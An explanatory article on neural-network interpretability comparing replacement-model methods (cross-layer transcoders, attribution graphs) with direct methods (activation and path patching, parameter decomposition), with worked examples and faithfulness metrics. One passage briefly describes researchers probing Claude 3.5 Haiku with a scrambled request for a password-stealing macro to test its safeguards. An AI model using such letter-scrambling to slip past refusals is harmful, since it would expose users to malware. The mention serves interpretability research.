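# Explaining a neural network without a replacement model: patching, neuron circuits and parameter decomposition

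## What is a replacement model, and what is it to explain a network without one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts as well as its behaviour. Most current work concerns language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers in such a model until it predicts well. Nobody writes down the steps the model uses to make a prediction, so researchers have to recover them afterwards.

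Circuit tracing, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, explains a neural network indirectly. Researchers train parts that are easier to interpret to imitate pieces of the network, substitute them for those pieces, and study the result, which they call a replacement model. Other methods keep the original network and explain it in terms of its own parts.

### The parts of a transformer

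A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

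$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector along the way. Since every component only adds, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus the output of each attention and MLP layer. That is why it makes sense to ask how much each one contributed.

Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position counts at the current one, and copies over transformed versions of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. The pattern depends on the text in a complicated way, but once the pattern is given, the copying is just matrix multiplication, which circuit tracing relies heavily on.

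An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original width. An MLP neuron is one entry of the long list, taken after the nonlinear function and before the down-projection. (In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron is the product of two such entries, but the idea is the same.) Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the choice of axes matters for neurons in a way that it doesn't for the residual stream. One could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing what the network computes.

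At the end, another matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A last step converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is a useful measure of how much more likely the model makes one token than another. After "The parents", for instance, we can subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are".

Weights are the entries of all these matrices. Activations are the vectors that the network computes on a particular text. Because the weights stay the same for every text once training ends, an account of them would cover runs that nobody has tried yet, whereas an account of activations describes one run or an average over many.

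### Superposition, and the turn to trained dictionaries

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. This makes them hard to use as units of explanation, even though neurons seem like the natural choice. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. For example, if three concepts lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with the first along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate responds to all three and is hard to interpret on its own.

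Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since polysemanticity can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need. This is of some importance here because superposition is the main reason for giving up on neurons as units of analysis.

Researchers who accepted it went looking for the hidden directions. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

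$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,z.$$

Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second pushes most of the numbers in $z$ to zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers label features by reading the texts on which they are most active. Many features are far easier to label than neurons.

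An SAE shows what a vector contains but not how the network computed one vector from another, because it leaves the nonlinear MLP between them unexplained. A transcoder addresses this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

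This step took the field from modelling what a network represents to modelling what it computes, and Olah (2025) admits in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to having underrated it at the time. Unlike a dictionary of what the network represents, a transcoder makes a claim about computation, and it can produce the right output by a different method from the network's, much as two sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. Some evidence suggests that transcoders get closer to the network's own parts than SAEs do. In a controlled test where the true output directions were known, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared them with the directions each method learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match.

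Circuit tracing uses a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input at one layer but may add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over every layer up to it:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. The attraction is shorter explanations. If a network keeps re-amplifying "Copenhagen" for seven layers, ordinary transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features and a CLT can show one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured an average path from prompt to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT, against 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. The price is training time, which they estimated at about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion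 parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version.

### How circuit tracing builds an attribution graph

The end product is an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt whose arrows estimate how much each unit contributed to later units and to the output. To build one, researchers first train the CLT on a large body of text. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A 10-million-feature CLT for a small 18-layer research model had a lower error, about 11.5%.

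Next, the CLT replaces the MLPs, while the attention layers stay. The result is the replacement model. When it runs by itself, it matches the original only loosely, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token agreed with the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the figure.

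To match the original network more closely, the researcher restricts the replacement model to a single prompt. The researcher runs the original network on that prompt, records its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and holds both fixed. At every layer and token, the researcher also adds a constant, called the error term, equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's approximation of it. If the MLP's output along some direction is 1.0 and the CLT's is 0.8, the error term is 0.2 along that direction. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model, and it reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

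The exact match is no evidence that the CLT has the mechanism right, because a CLT with random weights would also match exactly, with enormous error terms. The important measure is how much of the computation the error terms account for.

With those quantities fixed, the total input to any feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

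$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A source active at 2.0 with a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and all such contributions together make up the target's input before its own threshold applies. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops dead when it reaches one.

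The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the last step is to prune it. The software scores each node by its influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths. By default, it keeps the nodes that carry 80% of the total influence and the arrows that carry 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and roughly one in 500 of the arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph had 55 nodes.

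Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a good example of the graph that circuit tracing produces, using one transcoder per layer on the open model Qwen-3 14B. The prompt ends "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continues with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features that favour "an" over "a", so the upcoming noun determines the article before it. Hanna and Ameisen then subtracted the accountant features' contribution from the original network's MLP outputs. Across their examples, removing such features lowered the probability of the correct article when it was "an" but had little effect when it was "a". Circuit tracing depends on such checks because the graph by itself describes only the local replacement model.

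The graph leaves out some of the model's computation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the attention head found the right place to copy from. The graph also can't explain the computation in its error terms. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens; the rest starts in error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), the best of the four designs compared, scored 0.617 on 100 prompts, which leaves almost two fifths of the influence unexplained.

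### Three different things called a replacement

The word "replacement" is now also used for procedures that have little in common with this one. This is confusing because some methods that work on the original network are described in their own papers as using a replacement model.

A CLT or transcoder used in place of the MLP is a trained substitute with its own weights and units. It computes a different function, which matches the original only as closely as training made it. The term "replacement model" is clearest when used only for this case.

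A linearised model is the original network with its nonlinear steps frozen at the values they took on one prompt, so it has no new parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call theirs a replacement model, but its forward pass, the computation from prompt to output, is identical to the original's. It differs only in its gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if some unit changed. For example, SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLPs, multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x=2$ that number is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the 0.88 leaves the output at 1.76 but changes the slope from 1.09 to 0.88. Input times slope is then 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so the contributions add up to exactly the output. The true slope would give 2.18, more than the actual output, but it correctly describes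 the effect of a tiny change in the input. Linearising therefore makes the contributions add up but loses some accuracy about small changes, so it helps that Arora and colleagues use their linearised model only to choose neurons, which they then test on the unmodified network.

A masked model keeps the original architecture but scales down or removes some of its weights. It belongs to parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out the approach, the pieces must add up to the original weights while as few as possible are needed on any one input. In the version of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a mask between 0 and 1 multiplies each piece:

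$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\,\vec U_c \vec V_c^{\top}.$$

When every mask is 1, the pieces add up to the original matrix, apart from a small remainder that the method tracks separately. The method is "direct" because the pieces have to add up to the network's existing weights, even though finding them takes a lot of training.

Circuit tracing mixes two of these, since its local replacement model contains a trained stand-in and also freezes attention and normalisation. One borderline case is the method in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which keeps only the most active of the original neurons and trains a single linear map to correct each layer's output. The units are the network's own, but the map is a trained addition, so this counts as a mild replacement model.

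A direct method explains the original network without a trained substitute. The simplest, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another and observes the effect on the output. It uses no substitute at all, whereas methods that estimate the same effects from gradients often use a linearised model, and parameter decomposition uses masked models.

### How to score a circuit

All of these methods identify a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's units and connections that is thought to produce a given behaviour. The standard test is ablation, removing a unit's contribution and seeing what happens. Researchers can set the unit to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on some other text. Zero may be a value that the unit never takes in normal use, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that a circuit's score can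 depend heavily on such details.

Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, averaged over a set of examples. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ with every candidate unit ablated, $m(C)$ with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\bar C)$ with only the circuit ablated. The definitions that Arora and colleagues use are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

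Suppose the behaviour is verb agreement and $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5, leaving 3.5 points to explain. The circuit alone scores 3.65, so its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.9. With the circuit removed and everything else intact, the model scores 1.2, so the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2.

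Completeness here measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so a lower score is better, and a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Attribution graphs have an unrelated "completeness score", where higher is better. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms, and *Cross-Layer TopK* reached 0.902 on it.

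A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. If either of two attention heads is enough for a model to produce the right verb, a circuit containing just one of them has a faithfulness of 1, because that head can produce the verb alone. Its completeness is also 1, because the model can still produce the verb with the other head when the circuit is removed. Faithfulness alone would not reveal that the circuit is missing half the mechanism. The original definition of completeness was stricter. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), it required the circuit and the full model to behave alike under *any* further removal of parts.

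Both scores concern outputs, and a wrong mechanism can also produce matching outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness instead requires that an explanation's parts match separable parts of the original computation, so that changing one of them corresponds to a change one could make in the network itself. There is no agreed measure of this. Ameisen and colleagues perturb the local replacement model and the original network in the same way and compare the downstream effects. Bushnaq and colleagues test whether the output is preserved when any combination of supposedly unneeded weight pieces is removed. Doing well on one of these tests does not guarantee doing well on the other.

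Replacement models can be unfaithful even when their outputs are right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy case in which CLTs replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A direct method rules out this failure because a neuron in the explanation is a neuron in the network, but it can still pick the wrong neurons or get the connections between them wrong. It also gives up features trained to be readable. The methods have been applied at very different scales. Anthropic used a replacement model to trace circuits in a commercial model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model of 67 million parameters directly. Does working on the original network make explanations more faithful, and how much readability and scale does it lose?

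## How can a replacement model misdescribe the original network?

A replacement model can misdescribe the original network in two ways. Its outputs can differ from the network's, which anyone can check by running both on the same text. It can also produce the same outputs through a different computation. The second failure is harder to detect and more serious, because the replacement model is meant to show how the network computes its outputs.

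### Different outputs

Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues measured in 2025 for full replacement. Errors grow from layer to layer partly because the CLT was trained only on the original network's activations, but in the replacement model it receives inputs unlike those.

Bushnaq and colleagues isolate this effect by testing transcoders in three ways: giving every layer its input from the original network, letting errors pass from layer to layer, and replacing one layer at a time. Transcoders that copied each MLP's computation exactly would score about the same on all three tests.

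Some published agreement figures are much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% to 99% for four Qwen-3 models with one transcoder per layer. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 50%, because the prompts all come from an AI agent's memory system and stop partway through a JSON template, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the test included the error terms.

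For attribution graphs, the usual measures are the replacement score and the completeness score. Both begin by taking the size of each arrow and rescaling the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1:

$$\hat A_{s\to t} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}.$$

Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's influence. The replacement score is based on whole paths back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score uses only the direct inputs to each node and averages the results across nodes, giving influential nodes more weight.

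Completeness is always the more flattering number for a long chain. If a tenth of the input at every step came from error terms, completeness would be 0.9, but a chain of five steps would have a replacement score of only 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Recent CLTs look much like this. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, differing in the rule that decides which features may be active:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
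|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on the much smaller GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

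A good replacement score can't rule out the second kind of failure. JumpReLU reconstructs the MLPs worst of the four designs but still comes second on replacement, apparently because its extra active features give influence more routes. Shorter paths also raise the score, since they have fewer places to run into an error term. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders had almost equal completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Some of that gap may reflect a better explanation, but a CLT that skipped steps the network really takes would also have shorter paths and therefore a higher score.

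Error terms hide how much the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) missed, because they make the replacement model's outputs match the original network's however large the gap. They can also hide causes. The part of the MLP output that an error term covers depends on earlier layers, but the graph doesn't trace that dependence. If the interesting part of a computation falls in an error term, the graph shows only its effects.

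For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that steals passwords, scrambling the letters of the request, and the model refused. They could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The prompt was unlike the CLT's training text, as attempts to get around a model's safeguards often are.

### The same outputs by a different route

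Olah built a very simple case of a transcoder that gets the right answer in the wrong way. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data, with a penalty on active features, finds the network's own solution, with features that match the neurons.

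Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, turn up again and again. The network has no special treatment for $p$, but the transcoder developed one. It grew a feature that contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Take $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$ as an illustration. On $p$ itself, the feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs $p$, which is correct. On most other inputs it stays at 0. Meanwhile, the ordinary features for the first three numbers rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$.

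The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ because the memorised solution uses one active feature on $p$ instead of the three in the network's own solution. Olah found that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such features form, so both must be present. Repeating $p$ in 5% of the data was enough for one to form.

The two solutions give the same output on $p$ but different outputs when the input changes slightly. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature then has the value 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so the transcoder that uses it returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Someone reading this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network recognises $p$ as a whole and that its second output depends on its first input.

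Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the network's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's has ones in all nine places. So one can add the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

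Calculating the full tables would take a great deal of compute, but comparing their effects on random vectors estimates the same quantity with little compute. In the toy model, this method removed the memorising feature and left the ordinary features slightly inaccurate.

Olah presents all this as preliminary and points out two problems. First, a transcoder can lower the penalty without matching the network any better, by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which strongly affect the slope but are barely active. The second and more awkward problem is superposition. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the concept and nine small ones that a good explanation should leave out. So a perfect match isn't the goal, and it's unclear how close a transcoder should come.

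Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, compared with 0.58 for the two tables in the example above. Almost all of the 0.3 came from features that closely match a single neuron; the remaining features reached about 0.05 by themselves. Some of the shortfall may be the harmless kind that Olah describes, and Jacobians only capture the response to small changes, but 0.3 is still low for a replacement meant to reproduce the MLP's computation.

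Accurate reconstruction of activations is also weak evidence that a replacement model is faithful to the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds transcoders to one model's MLPs so that they imitate a reasoning-trained version, then tests the result by swapping in only some of the layers. Without one term of the training objective, the internal activations still closely matched the target's, but the outputs were substantially worse when only some layers were swapped in.

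### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder can use the wrong features within a layer, but it must reconstruct each layer's output from that layer's own input. A CLT's early features can write directly to later layers, so it doesn't have this constraint. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can lead a CLT to misdescribe a network, using a hand-built example whose workings are known exactly.

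The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when the first XOR is true, and g + h does the same for the second. The second layer has one neuron,

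$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both XORs are true. The computation takes two steps, and the second step depends entirely on the first.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer, which together formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did find the second step, reading only from e, f, g and h.

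The CLT's training penalty rewards the shortcut. In the recipe of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big),$$

where $W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ strings together everything that feature $i$ writes to all later layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Strung together, those vectors have a length of √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing to its own layer, would have a total length of 9. The tanh flattens large values, which makes the single feature cheaper still. Under a TopK rule, the extra writing costs nothing at all, because the rule only counts active features. Replacing a deep computation with a shallow one usually takes many more features, but a feature that is inactive on an input adds nothing to the penalty there.

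A lookup table is easy with 16 inputs and may be impossible for most of what a language model does, so the evidence from real models matters. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had often more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way were about even. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, it built up steadily through the network. (The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma came from different projects, so part of that contrast could be due to training.)

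The case study uses the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model writes "sell". The per-layer graph shows two groups of features, one promoting forms of the word "sell" and the other promoting any present-tense verb. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling", and suppressing them on an invented licence also turned its verbs into "-ing" forms. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. It shows early, token-level features feeding the answer almost directly, as if the model relied only on memorisation.

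The two graphs would lead a researcher to different conclusions about how the model handles unfamiliar licences. Gemma's true circuit is unknown, but the effect on the invented licence favours the per-layer graph.

Other work shows signs of the same tendency. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the CLT had more active features in early layers than their difficulty warranted (13.8 in the third layer) and fewer than one in the last layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in two open CLTs that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93, though they call this preliminary.

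Ameisen and colleagues noticed the risk of misdescription in their own Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph does not show this mutual reinforcement.

The most direct fix would change the penalty to add up the lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers gives a penalty of 9 instead of 3. This may not be enough, because a researcher who tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would lose some of the compactness that made CLTs attractive.

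### What a test on the original network can settle

The main defence of circuit tracing is that researchers use the graph to form hypotheses, which they then test on the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses the best-known example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active as an intermediate step. When researchers suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the original model answered "Sacramento".

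When a replacement model's predictions hold in the original network, that is evidence that it hasn't badly misdescribed the computation, since its predictions would otherwise often fail. Ameisen and colleagues checked this more systematically by suppressing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

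Individual predictions can be specific, but they aren't always correct. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Olah also argues, on more theoretical grounds, that having to match the network's state after every layer limits how far a transcoder's method can differ from the network's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. The argument is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has to match each layer's output but doesn't have to compute it from that layer's input.

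The tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which then excites feature C. With attention patterns held fixed, A's effect on B is just multiplication by fixed weights, so the experiment is almost guaranteed to confirm it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Only the later effect on C tests the graph. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than enough to switch them off, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group of features matters, but it doesn't test the details of a graph strictly.

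The same disturbance had similar effects in the local replacement model and the original network one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverged more with each further layer. The graph is therefore least reliable for long chains of cause and effect, which also give a replacement model the most steps at which its computation can differ from the original's.

A deeper difficulty is that the features being changed still belong to the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the test leaves the problem "reduced and not removed", and both toy models support them. In the absolute-value example, suppose a researcher suppresses the transcoder's memorising feature on $p$ by subtracting its contribution from the original network's output. The first three outputs fall from 1 to 0, as the transcoder predicts, even though the original network contains no such feature.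 The experiment shows that this direction carries the answer on this input, but not that the network computes the three outputs together.

The Boolean network can pass the same sort of test. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, e and g are 1 and the answer i is 1. Suppressing the CLT's feature for this combination removes e and g from the first layer's output, and the original network's second layer returns 0. The CLT also predicts 0, but only because the suppressed feature was writing the answer directly.

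To tell the two accounts apart, we have to intervene on the step that the CLT left out. If we set e to 0 just before the second layer uses it and change nothing else, the original network's answer drops to 0, whereas the CLT's account implies that it should stay at 1. This experiment needs no transcoder feature, because the network itself computes e.

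## How does patching test a path through the original network?

Setting e to 0 only in the second layer's input is a simple case of path patching, in which researchers change what one part of a network passes to another and observe the effect on the output. Path patching developed from activation patching, a simpler experiment that changes a part's output for every later part.

### Copying an activation between prompts

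Activation patching needs two prompts and a measure of behaviour. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt. For example, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the information needed for that answer. It might mention three unrelated names, for instance. The measure is usually a logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

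The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activation of one unit, such as an attention head. Then the researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces that unit's activation with the saved one, and lets every later layer respond. If $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $m$ the logit difference, the effect of unit $u$ is

$$E(u) = m(x) - m\big(x;\; u \leftarrow u(x')\big).$$

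If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect is 2.0. That is exactly what this change does to the original network.

However, the number combines the unit's effects along every path. Suppose head A adds 1 to the input of head C and also causes head B to add 2 to it. If A outputs nothing on the corrupted prompt, patching A lowers C's input from 3 to 0. We can't tell from this drop that only 1 of the 3 came directly from A.

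### Isolating one path

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the two routes. They pick a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either an input to a later head or the final vector that produces the logits. The method then takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
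2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head at its clean value. Save the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, giving the receiver the saved input. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

In the example, the third run holds B at its clean value, so C's input falls from 3 to 2 and A's direct contribution is 1. The fourth run measures how much that contribution affects the answer. "Direct" means that the path goes through no other attention head. It may still go through the MLPs between sender and receiver, because they respond in the third run.

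Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the residual stream. Four routes lead from input to output, and we can give each its own copy of the input:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, we set $x_3$ to the corrupted prompt and the other three copies to the clean one. If the claim is true, the output stays the same. This test patches everything that should be unimportant under the hypothesis, whereas Wang and colleagues patch a path they suspect is important and check whether the output gets worse.

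Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses the marks to find what followed "N" last time. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's token-by-token loss, so the account was right about one mechanism but left out much of what these heads do. The figure rose to 73.5% after the researchers added paths for matching several recent tokens and for one head's tendency to repeat earlier tokens regardless of what came before them.

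### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known use of path patching. Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification and generated sentences for it from 15 templates. GPT-2 small preferred the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They worked backwards from the output and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads:

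| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by pattern matching |
| Previous token | 2 | Supply the marks that the induction heads use |
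| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching two others raised it. This shows which heads matter but not what they do, so they also examined the three heads' attention and weights. The heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When a name was fed through their weights, it came out among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

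Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". An attention head forms a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token; the best matches get the most attention. They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Without the signal from these heads, the name movers paid more attention to "John". Working on the original network has an advantage here, because circuit tracing fixes the attention patterns and so can't explain them.

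Wang and colleagues then used activation patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads send. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences that reversed the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. Reversing only the name cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position lowered it to −0.99, giving "John" the higher logit, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore mainly send the position of the name's first mention, plus a weaker signal about the name itself.

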